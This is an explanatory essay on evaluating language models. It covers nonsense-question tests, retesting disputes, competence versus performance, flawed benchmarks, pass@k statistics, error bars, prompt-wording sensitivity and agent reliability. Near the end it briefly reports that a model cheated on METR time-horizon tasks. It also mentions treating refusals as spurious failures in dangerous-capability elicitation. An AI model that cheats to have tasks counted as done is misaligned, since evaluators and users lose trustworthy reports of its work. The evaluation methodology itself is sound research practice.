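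A user called rictic responded with a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer questions about things that had really happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. With this prompt, which Willison reproduces in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, GPT-3 often rejected the nonsense. In the discussion under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, one commenter compared GPT-3's original answers to those of a student who assumes the teacher wants some answer to every question. Another pointed out that if Hofstadter and Bender asked everything in one session, the first invented answer became part of the prompt and set an example for the rest.

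One of the questions may not have been nonsense. Hofstadter and Bender asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and a commenter replied that an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours. GPT-3's answer of 18 hours and 33 minutes was still wrong, but rejecting the question would also have been wrong.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that rictic's prompt made GPT-3 separate ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sensible questions from nonsensical ones. To test this, Davis (2022) added a third option, "I don't know", gave three worked examples, and asked a set of questions including some that were meaningful but odd. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand.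 It correctly rejected a question about the prophet Amos' pet lobster, but replied "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. When it gave an actual answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged that it did better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart but was "certainly not reliable".

Davis's odd but sensible questions serve the same purpose as the Removed questions in CORE-100. Without them, an evaluator could mistake a model that rejects every unusual question for one that recognizes nonsense.

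The most careful defence of Hofstadter in the discussion is that telling a model some questions may be nonsense makes the nonsense much easier to detect. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model should begin by assuming that a question makes sense. The commenter guessed that the starting probability of nonsense is about 1 in 10,000, and that the warning raises it to about 1 in 3. To become 80 percent sure that a question is nonsense, a model needs evidence that favours nonsense by 8 to 1 with the warning, but by about 40,000 to 1 without it. A crude clue, such as the rarity of "transport" and "Egypt" together, might be enough for a model that has been warned, while one that hasn't would probably have to use what it knows about countries and bridges.

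These starting probabilities are guesses, but the argument shows why both sides could cite the same model. The "yo be real" prompt is good evidence that GPT-3 had some information that distinguished sense from nonsense, but weak evidence that it would have used that information without a warning, which is how Hofstadter tested it. Neither result is enough to support his conclusion that GPT-3 had no concepts at all.

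The settings mattered too. One commenter, using rictic's instructions, got "yo be real" in reply to a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Another reran the same questions with software that generated 20 candidate answers and kept the best-scoring one. GPT-3 then gave a sensible reply to most of the obscure questions, saying that there was no record, but it wrongly answered a question about fitting ten elephants into a Tesla. The second commenter wrote that "the capability is there" and blamed the earlier failures on bad sampling.

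Commenters later reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, handled Hofstadter's examples without a special prompt. So the published questions stopped producing wrong answers within about six months, but the type of error lasted longer. Wu and colleagues wrote a subtler version of the same test in 2026, using impossible requests, and even the best model failed many of them.

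### Fixing the examples or fixing the type

The blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued over the same question in June 2022, using two lists of failures that Marcus had helped publish. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) gave the prompts from those lists to a newer version of GPT-3.

The first list contained nine prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly in January 2020. For example, it had given 24 as the total number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each. By Alexander's scoring, the newer model got between five and seven of the nine right. The second list came from an MIT Technology Review article by Marcus and Davis (2020), in which the original GPT-3 had written, for example, that someone died after drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it. The newer model scored 4.5 out of six on these. Alexander also tried a similar example each time and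 found no sign that OpenAI had added the published answers by hand.

Alexander argued that the prompts caused some of the remaining errors. GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", where Marcus had expected "English". Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable continuation. When Alexander instead gave GPT-3 an unfinished sentence about the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, it supplied "English".

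The scoring depended heavily on judgement, as the half mark shows. In the prompt, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained and considers wearing a bathing suit to court. The newer GPT-3 wrote that this would not normally be appropriate, then had him wear it anyway. Alexander gave the reply half credit because it acknowledged the problem. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, lists the same reply among the examples that had "stood the test of time". Wu and colleagues' benchmark would also fail the reply, because it fails any model that identifies a problem and carries on regardless.

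Marcus granted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he argued that fixing examples doesn't fix the general problem, which he took to be that these systems have no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

Marcus quotes Davis's point that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not tell whether the new model did worse on the others. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the 2020 article, some answers had improved and others had got worse, and the overall difference was much smaller.

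Retesting only failures also produces apparent improvement by chance. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each of six questions correctly, and someone retests it on six it happened to miss, it will get at least four right about a third of the time without having changed. If its chance on each question is 20 percent, that will happen less than 2 percent of the time. Marcus and Davis did not report enough attempts per prompt to show which case applied. They had also first tried their questions on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and dropped the ones it handled reasonably, without keeping a record of them. Their list can therefore show that certain failures occurred, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

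They had a partial excuse because OpenAI had not given them access. Marcus writes that they could run only about 150 examples, through someone else's account, and that readers should not treat any single example as fully reliable.

Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, declined the bet because he also expected GPT-4 to have many problems, but he disputed what those problems would show. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and did noticeably better, so he saw no reason to conclude that improvement would stop short of human level. He also asked a five-year-old the questions, and the child scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63. Those percentages fit the 15 questions on the two lists, which would put the child one and a half questions ahead. This is only one child, but the comparison still raises a problem for Marcus, because if errors like these show that GPT-3 has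 no model of the world, they ought to show the same about the child.

Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* that Alexander had described him as claiming that the failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end. Alexander's post now reads "provide evidence". The difference matters because a failure can be evidence of a lasting limit without proving one.

Each of them chose a kind of evidence that could hardly count against his own view. Two skilled critics will find failures in any broad category as long as the error rate is above zero, even if it has fallen from 40 percent to 1. And a model can pass every published example without improving on the rest of the category. A better test would draw new questions from the category by a rule fixed in advance and give them all to both the old and the new model, including those the old model gets right.

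Alexander did make forecasts that later results could contradict. He gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for instance by beating a ten-year-old on such questions. The rise in SimpleBench scores to about the human baseline supports this forecast, but the results on car wash questions and impossible requests show that models were still making embarrassing errors in 2026.

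A separate bet ended in much the same disagreement. In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would master compositionality, correctly drawing several objects in stated relations, such as a red sphere on a blue cube, by June 2025. In 2025 he declared victory in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that this settled the general problem. He also suggested that the prompts might have leaked into the training data after Alexander published them. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeds on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly shifted the terms.

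### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to decide whether a creature that fails a test lacks an ability or just cannot show it. They distinguish competence, the knowledge a system has, from performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Competence in this sense is more idealized than capability. A person's knowledge of grammar may cover sentences of any length, but nobody can follow a sentence with twenty nested clauses, so people would fail any reasonable test of that capability.

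Babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. When they drop their toys, the cause is probably poor control of their hands rather than ignorance that things fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but the cause might be their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. His failure is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak, because vocal tracts can't explain it.

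Firestone draws three rules for comparing people with machines from research on image recognition.

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, although people cannot even see the changes. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the program, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly were fooled too.
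- Give people the machine's limits. Some programs label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they can choose only from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People can recognize an object from a small patch of a picture up to a point, after which a slightly smaller patch defeats them. Programs seemed to decline gradually instead, until researchers used patches chosen for programs, and then they showed the same sudden drop.

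The second rule applies to Rapidata's car wash survey. People chose between the same two options as the models, which is fair, but nobody has shown that a single model call is equivalent to a person quickly tapping an answer on a phone.

Firestone also describes a failure that persisted under fair testing. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The researchers could not attribute the failure to eyesight, the list of answers or a task tailored to people, since ducklings and insects can learn similar distinctions. Firestone allows that another test might reveal the ability and cites a brute-force solution by another team, so his conclusion covers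 only efficient learning by networks of that design.

A comparison can also be unfair if evaluators score animals and machines against an inflated picture of human competence, a habit that Buckner (2019) calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Measuring how people perform on the same test guards against this. The people who took the riddle test, for example, got half of the real riddles wrong.

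Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank applied this reasoning to language models in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024). They tested the same ability in more and less demanding ways. In one comparison, a model had either to produce an answer or only to assign a higher probability to the right option than to the wrong one. In another, the researchers either asked the model whether a sentence was grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

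A demanding format can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. The large model may seem to reason better partly because it better understands what the test requires. But comparing probabilities isn't always less demanding. When Hua and colleagues used this method on Gemma 2 9B, some templates made the model look far worse than its written answers did.

### Failures that come from the test

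In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reports that reasoning models' accuracy falls to zero when puzzles get large enough. The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy reached zero, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still fell to zero when the researchers gave the models the solution method.

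In a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen blamed the test. Models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for $N$ discs takes $2^N - 1$ moves. At about ten tokens a move, ten discs need 10,000 tokens and fifteen need more than 300,000, but the limit was 64,000. In a small preliminary test, models could solve the fifteen-disc version when Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves.

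The output limit explains failures from about thirteen discs upwards, but not those at ten, where the list of moves would have fitted easily. The entire list also had to be free of errors. A model that gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, will complete the seven-disc version 53 percent of the time, the eight-disc version 28 percent and the ten-disc version less than 1 percent. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. It may not be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the shrinking amount of reasoning.

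Lawsen's other objection was that the Apple researchers included unsolvable versions of a river-crossing puzzle, with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. A model that correctly replied that there was no solution would have scored zero. Those versions don't measure reasoning and should not have counted. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

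The replies therefore remove some of the evidence and change what the rest shows. A model that can write a program for the puzzle knows the method. If it cannot list a thousand moves without an error, that matters to anyone who wants it to carry out a long procedure without running code, but much less to someone who will let it run code.

Correct answers can also be marked wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark.

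More than half of the audited problems had defective tests, so a failure on one of them may not show where a model falls short. That share can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models tended to fail, and a defective test is one reason for failing. A defective test also doesn't mean that a particular model's solution was right, since a bad solution would fail it too.

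The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes passes harder to interpret. If a test rejects a correct solution because it checks for a detail the problem never mentions, a model that passes may have memorized the published fix.

### What a model can do and what it does every time

Whether a failure on an easy question matters depends on what the evaluator needs to know. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities to find out what a model can do at its best, for example whether it could help someone break into a computer network. An attacker can reword requests, build better tools and try again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 60 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. An evaluator who tries one prompt, sees a silly mistake and reports that the model cannot do the task has probably understated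 the risk.

In its *Guidelines for capability elicitation*, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, therefore advises evaluators to look at why a model failed. It separates real failures from spurious ones, which a developer or attacker could remove with modest effort. Spurious failures include badly formatted commands and refusals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, also publishes guidance on elicitation.

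A deployment test measures how consistently a model performs under the conditions its users will meet, so the average user's prompt matters more than the best one. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error only 36 percent of the time. In a deployment test, even one failure can be informative. If a company can accept one error in 1,000 requests, a model that meets that standard has only about a 2 percent chance of making an error in its first 20 requests.

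The same failure can therefore count for a lot in one test and very little in the other.

| What the evaluator finds | Test for a dangerous capability | Test for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds on a second attempt | It has the capability, unless it guessed | The first failure still counts |
| It succeeds with another prompt | It has the capability, if the prompt did not supply the answer | The failure counts unless the product will use that prompt |
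| The harness cut off its output or deleted its notes | The evaluator should fix the harness and test again | The failure counts if the product has the same fault |
| The marking rejected a correct answer | The failure shows nothing | The failure shows nothing, unless users need the format that the marking required |
| It fails with every prompt and tool tried | This is evidence of inability, and stronger if the attempts were varied | The model is unsuitable for the task as tested |

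In Jo's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare car wash question wrong 20 times out of 20, but usually got it right once the prompt made it state its task. Someone testing what the model can work out should record that it can solve the problem, while someone building an assistant that will receive the bare question should record the 20 failures. Gwern's argument suits the first kind of test, and Marcus' complaint about models that aren't "stable or trustworthy" suits the second.

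Some failures on easy tasks do limit what an attacker can achieve. If an attack has many steps and a mistake at any of them alerts the defenders, the attacker can't just start again, so even occasional mistakes make the model much less useful. An evaluator who wants to rely on this has to test the whole attack, including the checking and correction a competent attacker would add, rather than infer the result from a mistake in a chat about a car wash. By contrast, a customer who checks every answer, personally or with a program, may be able to use a model with a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a product working unattended.

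## How should evaluators report brittleness?

People testing a model for dangerous capabilities need to know what it can do at its best, while people planning to deploy it need to know what it does every time. Evaluators can't convey both with one accuracy figure, but they can in a short report if they run each question more than once.

### Repeated runs

Two measures summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, then

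$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, pass@10 is above 99.9 percent and pass^10 is about 3 percent. Both figures are correct, so a company could make the same model look nearly perfect or nearly useless by publishing only one of them.

These formulas apply to a single question, so an evaluator has to calculate the measure for each question and then take the average. Putting a benchmark's average score into them doesn't work, because the result depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose one model has a 70 percent chance of solving each question, and another always solves 70 percent of the questions and never solves the rest. Both average 70 percent, but the first has a pass^10 of 3 percent and the second a pass^10 of 70 percent.

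The true rate $p$ is also unknown. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ runs right, the evaluator can estimate both measures by considering every possible group of $k$ runs:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

GPT-5 was right in seven of Opper's ten calls. Of the 120 possible groups of three calls, 35 contain only right answers, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29 percent. Cubing 0.7 gives 34 percent, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average, because an overestimate of the success rate raises its cube more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

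Ten runs establish less than most readers would expect. To find the lowest true rate compatible with ten right answers out of ten, set the chance of that result to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

$$p^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74.$$

A model that scores ten out of ten could still fail about one time in four, and a model that scores zero out of ten could have a true success rate of 26 percent. Both figures are one-sided 95 percent bounds. For a score of seven out of ten, the two-sided 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent.

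Wunderlich sorted the 53 models in Opper's test into those that always, sometimes and never get the car wash question right. Ten runs per model are too few to separate these groups reliably. A model that is right 80 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of getting all ten runs right, and one that is right 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of getting all ten wrong. It takes 59 right answers in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a model is right at least 95 percent of the time, and 299 to show that it is right at least 99 percent of the time.

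### Error bars

Running one question many times gives no information about how the model does on other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with that uncertainty by treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. If a model scores $\bar s$ on $n$ independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}},$$

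and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. HumanEval, the programming benchmark, has 164 questions, so a score of 85 percent has a margin of about 5.5 points. MATH has 5,000, and a score of 65 percent has a margin of 1.3.

The formula assumes that each question provides separate evidence. Many benchmarks break this assumption. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of its questions. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. The evaluator takes how far each score lies above or below the average, adds these differences up within each group to get a group total $D_c$, and combines the totals:

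$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

If a model tends to get the questions in a group all right or all wrong, their deviations from the average score add up instead of cancelling, which increases the standard error. When Miller accounted for this grouping in Anthropic models' results on DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 arithmetic questions in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

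Different wordings of a question and repeated runs also form a group. An evaluator who asks 100 questions in five wordings each has 500 answers to only 100 questions. Długosz and colleagues made the same criticism of the 5,000 variants in *GSM-Symbolic*.

Repeated runs do make an average more precise, but with diminishing returns. If each question gets $K$ runs, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

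where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much the model's success rate differs between questions, and $E[\sigma^2]$ how much its answers to the same question vary by chance. This is the same kind of split as the one between items and wordings earlier, with runs in place of wordings. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, a second run cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the evaluator can afford a fixed number of answers and has plenty of questions, asking more questions once each gives the most precise average. The reason to repeat questions anyway is that a single run can't show whether the model is consistent.

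Setting the temperature to zero removes the chance variation, but it can also change the score, so Miller advises against it unless users will also run the model at zero. Suppose a model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Its average score is 67 percent. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, which is right on three-quarters of the questions, so its score rises to 75 percent even though its underlying answer probabilities are the same.

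Comparing two models requires a different calculation, because both usually find the same questions hard. Suppose model A scores 80 percent on 1,000 questions and model B scores 82. If an evaluator calculates the two standard errors separately and combines them, the difference of 2 points has a margin of about 3.4, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the two models differ on only 60 questions, of which B gets 40 right and A gets 20. The evaluator can then calculate the standard error from the question-by-question differences:

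$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error shrinks to 1.5 points, so the same 2-point lead is now statistically significant. This paired comparison needs no extra data, and it is also the right way to compare a model's scores on original and edited questions.

Miller illustrates the danger of skipping these steps with two invented models. Dreadnought beats Galleon on two benchmarks by about three points each and loses by 2.5 on MATH, the largest of the three, so it looks like the better model. But the paired, clustered intervals show that only Galleon's win is distinguishable from chance.

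Many benchmarks are too small to detect differences that people routinely report. Under reasonable assumptions, Miller estimates that an evaluator needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The Wharton study of GPT-4o used 198 questions. With that many, an evaluator could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points or more by running each question once, or about 7.5 points or more by running each question ten times.

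This kind of error bar covers only the choice of questions and random variation between runs. It doesn't cover errors caused by a harness that discards the model's notes or a marking program that rejects correct answers. It also doesn't correct for a biased sample, such as SaliTrap's collection of requests that had already caused failures.

### Many wordings at the cost of two

Testing 100 prompt templates on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions requires about 1.4 million answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates the spread of scores across templates from a small fraction of those answers.

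Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval fills in a scattered selection of cells, chosen so that every template and every question gets roughly the same number of tests. In its simplest form, it then fits a model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

The parameter $\theta_i$ describes how well template $i$ works, and $\beta_j$ describes how hard question $j$ is. PromptEval estimates both and uses them to predict the empty cells. It then averages the observed and predicted results in each row to score each template. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as line breaks and colons, to improve the estimates.

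Maia Polo and colleagues' method accurately estimated how MMLU scores were distributed over 100 prompt templates, with a budget equal to two ordinary evaluations. The median was easiest to estimate, and the extremes needed more model answers. They suggest reporting the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as the low end for users who know nothing about writing prompts.

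The last of these interpretations is doubtful. A template's score comes from using it for every question, but ordinary users phrase each request differently, so their results will be closer to the average over templates than to the score of one consistently bad template. The method also assumes that a good template helps on every question, but *Prompting Science Report 1* found that one opening greatly helped GPT-4o on some questions and greatly hurt it on others. PromptEval can therefore estimate how much an overall score depends on the template, but not how many individual answers would change.

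The same paper shows why it can be worth checking scores by subject as well as overall. For 15 open models, the differences between templates were fairly small when averaged over all of MMLU, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model with every template. Within a single subject, though, most models' scores on their best and worst templates were about 10 points apart on average. Evaluators who use a model as a judge should vary its prompt as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini 100 different judging prompts, 36 percent of the prompts changed its ranking of the four models it was judging.

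### Reporting the worst wording

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators should report how a model performs on the worst wording of each request. Users can't be expected to write ideal prompts, and someone with a single question has no set of known answers for testing different wordings. That person can use the worst-case performance to judge how bad the result might be.

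Cao and colleagues collected everyday requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and checked them by hand. A judge model estimated how likely each response was to beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 70B's scores averaged 29 percent. Taking only the lowest score for each request gave an average of 9 percent, and taking only the highest gave 55 percent. These are per-request measures, like the all-wordings and any-wording scores described earlier, and the lowest-score measure is much stricter than the score of the single worst template.

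The worst score also depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. For Llama 2 70B, it fell as follows.

| Wordings per request | Average of the lowest scores | Average of the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 11.2% | 52.2% |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% |

Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough because the curve flattens, but the lowest score was still falling by about half a point with each extra wording. If the model's responses or the judge's scores vary by chance, some of this drop would occur even if wording had no effect. Evaluators who report a worst case should therefore state how many wordings they used and test each one more than once.

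Evaluators can't reduce the number of wordings they test by identifying the bad ones in advance. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only about 2 percent of requests. The models couldn't reliably identify their own bad wordings either. When asked to choose between the best and worst wording of a request, Llama 2 70B picked the better one 59 percent of the time, and the other three models tested were close to 50 percent. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gaps may be different for current models.

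Reporting the score on the worst wording makes the most sense when one bad answer does serious harm. For most products that score is too pessimistic, because few users will type the worst of eleven wordings. Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, uses a more balanced format, plotting the ordinary score as a line inside a band that runs from the best edit to the worst. Readers need to know that this band is not a confidence interval, because adding edits can only widen it, whereas adding questions narrows a confidence interval.

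### Profiles in place of one score

A user can't tell from an average score, however precise, which questions a model will get wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), that score can't be used to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard. The lead author, Lexin Zhou, also led the 2024 study of error rates by human difficulty.

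The ADeLe method (for "annotated demand levels") rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A language model rates the questions using written rubrics, which made it possible to rate 16,108 of them.

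To profile a model, the researchers run it on these questions and plot its success rate against the demand on each scale. They then summarize each curve as an ability level. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The researchers would predict failure, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's level is only 2. The profile also shows what the model would need to improve.

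The scale for bundled work is particularly useful for interpreting failures on easy questions. Ten simple additions, marked right only if all ten are correct, require no harder math than one, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake. A long Tower of Hanoi puzzle also adds chances for mistakes without making each step harder. On an ordinary benchmark, failing either task looks like weak reasoning.

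Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and report that demand levels predict success on new questions better than standard methods that use the question's text directly, especially for unfamiliar tasks. They also found that a model's size mostly determined its knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic and, less predictably, on understanding people. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

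But ADeLe rates a question's demands, and brittleness concerns changes that leave those demands the same. If a typo or a paraphrase changes a model's answer, the two versions should still have the same ratings and get the same prediction. Profiles therefore complement testing each question in several wordings. They are most useful for counting errors on questions where every demand is low, because this defines "easy" more carefully than "most people would get this right".

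### Measuring reliability in agents

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching a database and then issuing a refund, so a single score for the final result misses much of what can go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve measures.

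| Dimension | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up under paraphrases, tool failures and changes in data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm the violations do |

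The study tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Each task had five runs, five paraphrases, and trials in which a tool failed 20 percent of the time. Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, particularly on GAIA. The models handled tool failures well, but some handled paraphrased instructions much better than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

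Their measure of consistent results is the average over tasks of

$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed. An agent that fails everything is therefore perfectly consistent. The researchers want this, because they aim to measure reliability separately from ability, but it means that nobody should read the number without the accuracy next to it.

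With five runs, the measure also overstates consistency, because the results often vary less by chance than the true success rate would predict. A task with a true success rate of 70 percent should score 0.16, but the average over many sets of five runs would be 0.33. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. Comparisons between models with the same number of runs are still informative.

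The robustness measure can miss changes in individual results. It divides accuracy with paraphrases by accuracy without them and caps the ratio at 1. If paraphrasing causes twenty new errors and removes twenty old ones, the agent gets a perfect score, although forty results have changed. Zhang and colleagues found many changes of this kind when they added irrelevant text. To measure how often paraphrasing changes the outcome, evaluators have to compare results task by task.

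Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into one reliability score but keep safety separate, because an agent that causes a disaster 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves well would still have a high average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list for systems that act on the world or keep memories. It also warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

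Faulty marking can distort all of these measures. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy and predictability both rose as a result. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that was confident and correct had been counted as overconfident.

### Current practice

Error bars were still uncommon when Miller wrote in 2024. Meta's Llama 3 report included them, but Miller thought its intervals were probably too narrow for reading tests, because it ignored clustering, and too wide for benchmarks that give partial credit. Two years later, Rabanser and colleagues wrote that agent benchmarks still typically report one accuracy figure from one run.

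Romanou and colleagues report that few benchmark makers check how much formatting affects what they measure. They cite *Measuring what matters*, a 2025 paper on construct validity by Bean and colleagues, including Romanou, so the two sources are not independent. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its name suggests. A science benchmark has less construct validity the more its scores depend on whether a model can handle quotation marks. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published two documents on benchmark evaluation, AI 800-2 and AI 800-3.

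Evaluators also need to report how much thinking a model was allowed. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking to save money, and they note that many evaluators do the same. But more thinking doesn't always make a model more stable. When Claude Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, typos, dropped words and extra spaces still lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without it.

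A recent METR result shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures, and the highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest.

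The three figures differ because they use different rules for what counts as completing a task, so more runs would not settle which is right. METR published all three with the rule behind each, which lets readers choose the one that suits their purpose. Someone worried about what a model could achieve by any means might give the cheating runs some weight, while a company that wants the work done honestly would not. ARC Prize likewise published separate, labelled scores for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

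### A specimen report

The report below is for an invented evaluation of an assistant that gives advice on errands. The company that built the assistant wants to know how often customers will get the right answer.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how often customers who type a short question about an errand get the right advice |
| System | Model X, version of 1 September 2026, with the product's own system prompt and default thinking and temperature |
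| Questions | 600 unpublished questions, in 300 pairs that differ in one fact; 50 people new to the questions averaged 95% |
| Answers | Four wordings of each question, five runs of each wording, 12,000 answers in all |
| Average | 88% right (95% interval 86 to 90, clustered by pair) |
| Repetition | 64% of questions right in all 20 answers, 98% right in at least one |
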